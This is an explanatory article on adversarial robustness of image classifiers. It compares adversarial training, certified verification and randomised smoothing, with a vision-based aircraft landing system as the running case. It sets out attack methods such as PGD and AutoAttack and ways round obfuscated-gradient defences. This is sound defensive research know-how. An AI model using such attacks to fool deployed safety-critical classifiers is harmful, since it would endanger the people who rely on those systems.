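# Certified Robustness and Randomised Smoothing Compared with Adversarial Training in Safety-Critical Systems

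## What problem do adversarial training and certification both address?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. An *adversarial example* is an input changed in this way that makes the model give a wrong output. Image classifiers are especially prone to adversarial examples. An attacker can usually make the network choose another class with a change too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial training* addresses this problem by training the network on adversarial examples that an attack finds during training. *Certification* addresses it with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter the output. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, is one way to obtain such a proof.

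The problem matters most where a network's output controls a machine, as when an aircraft lands with the help of a camera. A neural network finds the runway in the image, a geometric routine works out the aircraft's position from the runway's corners, and a controller acts on that position. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) considers such a system for small airports without an instrument approach. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes it as a backup for when satellite navigation or the radio-based Instrument Landing System fails or is jammed. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public dataset of runway images, adds a possible use in future airliners with a single pilot, who may not manage every landing task alone.

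In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained a standard object detector on 1024×1024-pixel LARD images. On unaltered test images it scored 95.1 for mean average precision, a detection score out of 100 that here counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. They then attacked 1,000 of the images in four ways, limiting each change to a Euclidean length of 1.0, and the score fell to between 1.6 and 16.0. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3.1 million colour values, moves each value by about 0.14 of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacks used full knowledge of the network and wrote the change directly into the pixel values, which is much easier than producing the same change on a real landing approach.

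### The set of allowed changes

A claim of robustness means little until it states which changes it covers. The *threat model* is the set of changes that an attacker is assumed able to make. Most work uses a ball around the original input x: every x + δ for which the size of δ is at most some ε. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example accordingly, as an input within distance ε of x to which the model gives a different output. Two measures of size dominate. For an input with d coordinates,

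- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²);
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A colour image has three coordinates per pixel, and the convention in this field scales each to lie between 0 and 1, so that one brightness step is 1/255. The two norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when every coordinate changes by the same amount, and the left-hand one does when only one coordinate changes. Because d is in the thousands or millions, √d is large, and it grows with resolution.

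| Colour image | d | √d | Greatest ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 | ℓ∞ radius that an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 4.60/255 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 | 0.66/255 |
| 1024×1024 | 3,145,728 | 1,774 | 55.6 | 0.14/255 |

An ℓ2 guarantee of radius 1 on a 224×224 image covers a uniform change of less than one brightness step, but much larger changes to a few values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a change of length 1 could move one pixel by 255 steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 also gives a weak guarantee. An ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 implies an ℓ2 guarantee of only 8/255, about 0.03, because an attacker limited in ℓ2 can put the whole change into one coordinate. On the 224×224 image, neither the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255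 nor the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains the other, so a result in one norm is not simply a stronger or weaker version of a result in the other.

Some changes fit neither ball. Anderson and colleagues cite stickers on a stop sign, which mislead a classifier even though people notice them and can still read the sign. A threat model may also limit what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the network's weights and gradients, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs. This distinction affects how well an attack works, but a proof that covers every change in the set holds however the attacker chooses one.

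### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Researchers most want to know the *true robust accuracy*, the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute this for most networks, so researchers bound it from above and below. *Empirical robust accuracy*, the upper bound, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. *Certified accuracy*, the lower bound, is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of output within the threat model.

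An attack tries finitely many changes out of infinitely many. If one of them works, the input is certainly not robust. If none works, an untried change may still succeed, so the inputs that survive include all the robust ones and perhaps some others. Proofs err in the opposite direction. A *sound* verifier never certifies a false claim, so every certified input is robust, but the verifier may fail to certify inputs that are robust as well. Hence, for one model, one test set and one threat model,

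certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack breaks 300 of these, and a verifier certifies 500, then the true robust accuracy lies between 50 and 65 per cent. A better attack or a tighter proof could settle the remaining 150 images. A network that scores 60 per cent under attack may well be less robust than a different network with a certified accuracy of 45 per cent, because the first figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound.

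How misleading the upper bound can be depends on the attack. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had seemed to work. More recently, Theau and Ducoffe tested the landing system by rotating the camera image instead of adding pixel noise, searching for the rotation that most displaced the estimated position. A standard attack that follows the gradient of the error often did worse than picking rotations at random, so testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the system seem safer than it was. A low certified accuracy can be just as uninformative, because a loose proof method may certify almost nothing about a network that no attacker can break.

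### One case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier the two bounds meet. Let the classifier choose between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this shift is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ in size. The sign cannot flip as long as that product stays below |w·x + b|. Every change shorter than

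R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

is therefore harmless, and R is also the distance from x to the decision boundary. That is the proof. The matching attack moves x straight towards the boundary, along w or against it, and reaches it after exactly R, so no larger radius is possible.

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the ℓ2 radius is R = 20/5 = 4. Moving x by 4 in the direction opposite to w gives (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0. In the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7, so the radius falls to 20/7, or about 2.86. When all d weights have the same size, the ℓ∞ radius is smaller than the ℓ2 radius by a factor of √d. Even a linear model can therefore have a large margin in Euclidean distance and still change its prediction when every pixel changes by a tiny amount.

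### Why deep networks have no such formula

A deep network alternates linear maps with a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active ReLUs, the whole network is linear, and a linear programme (an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently) can find the worst input change for that pattern. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network with n ReLUs may split the problem into 2ⁿ cases. Its test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. The nearest piece of the decision boundary could belong to any of them.

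Katz and colleagues also argued that no clever method is likely to avoid this blow-up in every case, because the problem is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if a quick check can confirm any "yes" answer once someone supplies a suitable witness. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think impossible. The argument turns a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes the expression

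1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if at least one of its literals q is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses. Its output can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver of 3-SAT.

The original proof had two gaps. Its method for restricting real inputs to 0 and 1 did not quite work, and it used an input as the witness without showing that the input could be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired both. Their witness is the pattern of active ReLUs, which can be checked with a linear programme. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard over any set of inputs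 with some volume, including arbitrarily small balls, so a small threat model does not help either.

Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists. Certification requires showing that none exists, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places such problems in the complementary class, co-NP. An adversarial example is short evidence of a violation, which anyone can check by running the network once. There is no known form of evidence for robustness that is comparably short for every network, and a proof may have to cover a great many cases.

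These results concern the worst case. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examined whether networks are hard to verify only when their weights happen to line up exactly. He proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight. He notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their 300-ReLU networks because many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. Still, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that difficult properties often cannot be verified within a reasonable computing budget, even though verifiers have been getting faster for years.

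A verifier that is both sound and *complete* can settle every claim, given enough time. Many practical verifiers are incomplete. They either certify an input or return no answer, and they sometimes return no answer for an input that is robust.

Both approaches in this comparison are ways around the same intractable quantity, the greatest loss (the training measure of error) that any allowed change can cause:

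max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in the threat model,

where f is the network, y the correct label and L the loss. Adversarial training, which minimises this maximum as best it can, puts the result of an attack in its place. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, that result is never above the true maximum and may fall short of it. *Certified training* instead minimises a proved upper bound on the maximum, which may lie far above it.

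### A label, an action and a safe landing

The guarantees defined so far concern the label that a classifier gives to one input, but a landing aid also needs an accurate position. Its detector may keep reporting "runway" under every allowed change while the corners it marks drift by a few pixels, and the geometric routine can turn that small drift into a large position error. A certificate for the label would not limit this error, so Theau and Ducoffe set a limit of 1,000 metres on the position error itself. The median error was already about 200 metres on 1,000 unaltered images.

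For a controller, the guarantee is instead about an action. The ACAS Xu networks take the speeds and courses of two aircraft and output an advisory, such as to turn or to hold course. Katz and colleagues proved that, for certain inputs, small changes to the sensor readings do not change the advisory. An unchanged advisory can still be a poor one, and whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on how both then fly.

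The vehicle's safety depends on the whole run. In a *closed loop*, the controller's action moves the aircraft, which changes the next camera image, so an error in one image affects the following ones. Shoouri and colleagues wrote their specifications for the landing itself, checked them against data from real flights, and searched a flight simulator for approaches that violated them. One misread image may do no harm if the next ones correct it, but a series of small errors, each within its permitted bound, may carry the aircraft off the approach path. Proofs about single images cannot rule this out without a model of how the aircraft moves between images.

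## What does adversarial training achieve, and why does it give no guarantee?

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool with the kind of change used in training, but it proves nothing about any particular input. Its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who state the aim as two nested optimisations:

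min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the threat model and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss for one image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep this loss small on average.

### One training step

The usual attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Despite the name it climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. For each batch of training images, the training program carries out these steps:

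1. Start at a random point inside the ball of radius ε around the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the ball, by returning any value that has gone too far to the nearest allowed one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final, altered image, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

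For an ℓ∞ ball, steps 2 and 3 amount to

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) ),

where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with ε at 8 levels. A colour value of 100 could then move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection returns to 108.

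Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which image gives the highest loss. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments. The trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 45.8 per cent. The method also needs a large network, because small ones sometimes ended up predicting the same class for every image.

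### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave designers a way to adjust how much clean accuracy a network loses. They split a network's errors under attack into images it misclassifies even without an attack and images it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can shift each input by up to ε can make it fail on all of them, because a point with the other label is always within reach. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack.

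Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)) over x′ in the ball.

The first term penalises wrong labels on unaltered images. The second penalises disagreement between the predictions for x and for a nearby x′, whatever the true label, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. PGD again does the inner search. The weight 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy the designer gives up for robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, about 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured:

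| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight grows, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points under attack and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and loses about 5. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed.

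### Why a low training loss proves nothing

The loss that PGD finds for an image is only a lower bound on the maximum loss over all allowed changes. Training can reduce this bound while the true maximum stays high, and the gap is not visible in the training loss. Even if PGD always found the true maximum, a sufficiently small loss would prove only that no allowed change could alter the label of that training image. A certificate has to hold for the image that the system receives in use.

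Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing stronger attacks by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. Random restarts are a weak test for such maxima. If only a millionth of the ball led to one, 100,000 random starts would miss it about nine times in ten.

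When the inner search is weaker, a network can learn to resist the attack used in training yet have almost no robustness to a stronger one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the repeated small steps of PGD with one full-length step, so training takes far less computation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that often follows, called *catastrophic overfitting*. Within a few passes through the training data, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and may exceed clean accuracy. *SORA* attributes this to the fixed length of the step, because the network can fit points at that distance and still misclassify points closer to the original input. One network trained at 8/255 did well against single steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255, even though these change the input less. Judged by the training loss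 alone, the training would have appeared successful. PGD is much less prone to the problem because it visits more varied points.

### Broken defences and AutoAttack

The same weakness affects testing, where a poor attack makes a defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the gradient was missing, wrong or useless, so an attack that followed it failed to find adversarial examples that existed nearby.

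Athalye and colleagues found a way round each kind of obstacle:

- Some defences clean up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. The attack runs this operation as normal, but computes the gradient as if the operation had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true.
- Some alter the image at random before classifying it. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
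- Others run a long optimisation loop on the image, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attack rewrites the problem in new variables that avoid the loop.

On their own, six of the seven defences kept between 0 and 9 per cent accuracy, and the seventh kept 55 per cent. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent on CIFAR-10, in line with their original claim. Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, much as random rotations often beat the gradient attack on the landing system. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation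 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so passing the checklist does not prove that a defence is sound.

Part of the trouble was that every team chose and tuned its own attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. They first identified two faults in ordinary PGD. Its step size never changes, so the search levels off early. Its usual loss, the cross-entropy, also has almost no gradient when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 changes no decision, yet it can round the gradient to zero and stop the attack. They therefore added a loss that ignores scale:

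−(z_y − the highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a correctly classified image with scores of 8, 5 and 2, this gives −3/6 = −0.5, and it gives the same value if the scores are 8,000, 5,000 and 2,000.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and halve their step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, is a white-box attack with a different design. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so obfuscated gradients do not hinder it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 per cent. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.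 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted it as its standard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models and listed the AutoAttack score and the best known accuracy estimate for each.

### Unbroken and unproved

A network can be highly accurate under attack without a verifier being able to prove that it is robust. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training, includes for comparison a network trained with PGD on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. The network classified 99.47 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and 98.97 per cent under AutoAttack. MN-BAB, a leading verifier, was run on the first ten test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each, and it certified none of them.

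The verifier ran out of time without proving robustness, but no attack succeeded either, so the network may well be robust on all ten images. PGD training computes the loss at single points, so it does not favour weights that let a verifier find tight bounds over the whole ball.

Mao and colleagues report the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero, but they base this on only ten images. If the ten were a random sample, a true figure as high as 26 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Even 26 per cent is far below the 98.26 per cent certified accuracy of a network with the same architecture that had certified training, using interval bounds that cover the whole ball. That network's accuracy under attack was 98.27 per cent, so the lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy almost meet. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere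 between its own two bounds.

### Outside the trained threat model

Adversarial training also fits the network to one set of changes. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks at several ℓ∞ radii and attacked each one at all of them. They also built a single network, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), that receives the expected radius as an extra input. A small added module uses this number to rescale and shift the network's internal features, and training draws a radius at random from a set of five. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD:

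| Training radius | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| TCN, given the test radius | 93.9% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

A network trained at 2/255 loses most of its advantage at 8/255, and one trained at 8/255 loses 11 points of accuracy on unaltered images. The TCN avoids much of this compromise with only 4.6 per cent more parameters, but it has to be set for an expected radius, and the defender does not know which radius an attacker will use. When Hou and Liu set the TCN for no attack and then attacked it at 8/255, its accuracy was 11.7 per cent. Setting it for 8/255 every time worked much better and still gave 87.4 per cent on unaltered images. The approach was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With a larger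 network, the TCN scored 21.8 per cent at 8/255, against 39.6 per cent for a network trained at that radius alone. Hou and Liu also tried radii absent from training, such as 5/255 and 7/255, and the TCN did better than the fixed-radius networks. Those radii were all smaller than the largest one in training, so the result is weak evidence about stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the radius passed that value.

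An ℓ2 attacker can move a few colour values far beyond the 8/255 allowed in ℓ∞ training. Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness in other norms. Mądry and colleagues had found their MNIST network fairly accurate under large ℓ2 attacks, but they measured this with PGD, so their result is also an upper bound on robust accuracy. Training on several kinds of change at once helps, although Hou and Liu observe that improving accuracy against one kind tends to reduce it against another.

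### What speaks for adversarial training

Adversarial training works with almost any network because it needs only gradients, which ordinary training already computes. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, applied it to a pretrained image model with about 86 million weights on a single graphics card. They updated only 3.6 per cent of the weights, and on CIFAR-10 the resulting model withstood all four test attacks better than a version with every weight updated. Their images were at most 64×64, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method works for large networks than for large images. Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training, but it leaves the network's architecture unchanged, and the finished network still classifies an image in one pass. This is an advantage over methods that must run the network many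 times when a controller has a fixed time budget for each camera frame.

Adversarial training has also held up unusually well under attack. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists several rival approaches, including denoising the input and adding randomness, and reports that most were later defeated by attacks designed for each defence. Adversarial training has faced such attacks since 2017 and remains among the most effective defences. Better attacks have usually lowered the scores of adversarially trained networks, but not to zero. This is good evidence that such networks are hard to fool with known methods, and it may be enough for many uses.

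## How does randomised smoothing turn a noisy vote into a guarantee?

An adversarially trained network may withstand every known attack, but its decision boundary is usually too complicated for anyone to prove that a given image is safe. Randomised smoothing leaves that boundary unexamined. It builds a second classifier out of the first, and the proof concerns only the second. The original network f is the *base classifier*. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise η is added to the image x:

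g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each colour value gets independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the *noise level*. With colour values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is about 127 brightness steps, so the noisy copies look very grainy. An attacker who changes x shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, and the vote shares cannot change much.

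### From privacy to robustness

The first guarantee of this kind came out of research on privacy. A randomised computation A on a database is *differentially private* if changing one record barely alters the distribution of its results. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + γ,

where small values of β and γ mean strong privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose the noise makes a classifier private in this sense for every change up to length L. If the winning class has probability p_A, such a change can lower it to (p_A − γ)/e^β at worst. A rival with probability p_B can rise to e^β · p_B + γ at most. The winner therefore stays ahead if

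p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + (1 + e^β) · γ.

Gaussian noise on the pixels achieves this level of privacy when σ = L · √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) / β, for β up to 1.

Nothing computed from a private result can undo its privacy, so the network that follows the noise can have any design. This let Lecuyer and colleagues certify Inception-v3, a large network for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They placed a small noisy autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) in front of Inception-v3 and briefly trained the two together.

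Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger radius with the *Rényi divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The argument has three steps:

1. If two distributions of votes have different winners, the divergence between them is at least a certain threshold, which depends only on the two largest shares in the original vote.
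2. Passing two noisy inputs through the same classifier cannot increase the divergence between them.
3. Two Gaussian clouds with noise level σ and centres a distance ‖δ‖₂ apart have a divergence of a‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²), where a is an adjustable parameter greater than 1.

The winner cannot change as long as the divergence in step 3 is below the threshold in step 1. Both guarantees are valid, but Cohen and colleagues showed that the smoothed classifier is always more robust than either of them indicates.

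### The exact radius

Suppose the base classifier chooses class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

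If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. For the same vote, the certified radius is at most 0.20 under the privacy argument and at most 0.52 under the divergence argument.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and can behave randomly. The radius grows in proportion to σ only if the winner's share of the vote stays the same under the extra noise. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers that share from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.52.

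### Proof for two classes

We know only that f labels at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as A. To certify the prediction against a change δ, we need to find the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ that f could label as A.

Imagine designing the worst possible f. The region where it answers A must hold a probability of at least p_A in the cloud around x, and should hold as little as possible in the cloud around x + δ. The density of the second cloud at a point z, divided by that of the first, is

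exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2) / σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It is lowest for points far from x in the opposite direction, so these points add the least probability around x + δ for a given probability around x. The worst f's region therefore consists of the points farthest in that direction, with a total probability around x of exactly p_A. This region is a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

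No other region with the same probability around x gives A a lower share around x + δ. Compared with the half-space, any such region leaves out some points behind the boundary and includes an equally probable set of points in front. Every point in front has a higher ratio than every point behind, so the exchange can only raise A's share around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics uses the same reasoning to show that the most powerful test between two hypotheses compares the ratio of their densities with a threshold.

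What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of x. It lies ‖δ‖₂ closer to x + δ. The share of A among noisy copies of x + δ is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

and this exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which completes the proof.

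With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a change of length 0.3 can reduce the winner's share to 0.75 at worst, and a change of length 0.6 to 0.53. With more than two classes, the proof uses a second half-space for the runner-up, whose share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖₂ reaches the radius R given above.

### Why the vote supports no larger radius

The half-space in the proof is a possible base classifier, and it produces exactly the observed vote. If δ is longer than R, the smoothed version of this classifier gives a different answer at x + δ. Because the real network and this classifier produce the same vote, a certificate based on the vote alone cannot include δ. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the set of changes that Gaussian smoothing provably resists is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

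For a linear base classifier, R is also the true distance to a change of class. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the input was 4 units from the boundary. With σ = 2, the winning class's share of the vote is Φ(4/2) ≈ 0.977, and the theorem gives R = 2 × 2 = 4. Smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change any of its decisions.

The theorem gives the largest radius that the vote alone can guarantee, but when the boundary is curved, the true radius for a particular network may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme one-dimensional example. Let σ = 1, and let f answer B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A wins with 54 per cent of the vote, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving x in either direction puts more of the noisy samples outside B's interval, which increases A's share. The smoothed classifier therefore answers A everywhere,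 and its true radius is infinite.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so the practical method samples them. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for classifying an image and another for certifying it. Both take a failure rate α, which is 0.001 in most of their experiments. PREDICT works as follows:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run each through f and count the votes.
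2. Take the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split those n_A + n_B votes so unevenly. If the probability of a split at least that uneven is α or less, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose 100 copies give 55 votes to "runway", 30 to "road" and 15 to other classes. If the 85 votes for the top two classes were fair coin tosses, they would split that unevenly about nine times in 1,000, so PREDICT abstains. With 1,000 copies and the same proportions, it would return "runway". On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies each, and on 1 per cent with 10,000. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

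CERTIFY also has to bound the winner's share from below:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and choose the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh set of n copies, typically 100,000, and count the candidate's votes, k.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound p_A that exceeds the candidate's true share with probability at most α.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

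The procedure needs separate samples because a class often leads a count partly by luck. If two classes each had a true share of one half, the leader of 1,000 votes would have about 513 on average, so estimating its share from those same votes would give too high a figure. If step 1 picks a class that is not the true winner, that class has a true share of at most one half, so with fresh votes step 3 puts its bound above one half with probability at most α.

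Step 4 sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one rival. This is always safe, but it sometimes makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. If A had a share of 0.6 and no other class had more than 0.1, the full formula would give a radius of 0.77σ and the shortcut only 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues found that one runner-up usually takes most of the remaining votes, so the shortcut tends to reduce the radius only slightly.

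The guarantee is weaker than that of a sound verifier because each run of CERTIFY can return too large a radius, with probability up to α. With α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 images would receive false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this, which lowers a measured certified accuracy of 49 per cent on 500 images to about 48 per cent.

PREDICT, the procedure that stands in for g, can also abstain where g would return the certified label. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the winner but may be able to bring the vote close to a tie. In the running example, a change of length 0.6 could reduce the winner's share to 53 per cent, and PREDICT with 100 copies would then nearly always abstain. A designer who needs an answer as well as a stable label can certify a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a larger share. Keeping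 that share above 70 per cent, for instance, limits the radius to 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.52) = 0.38.

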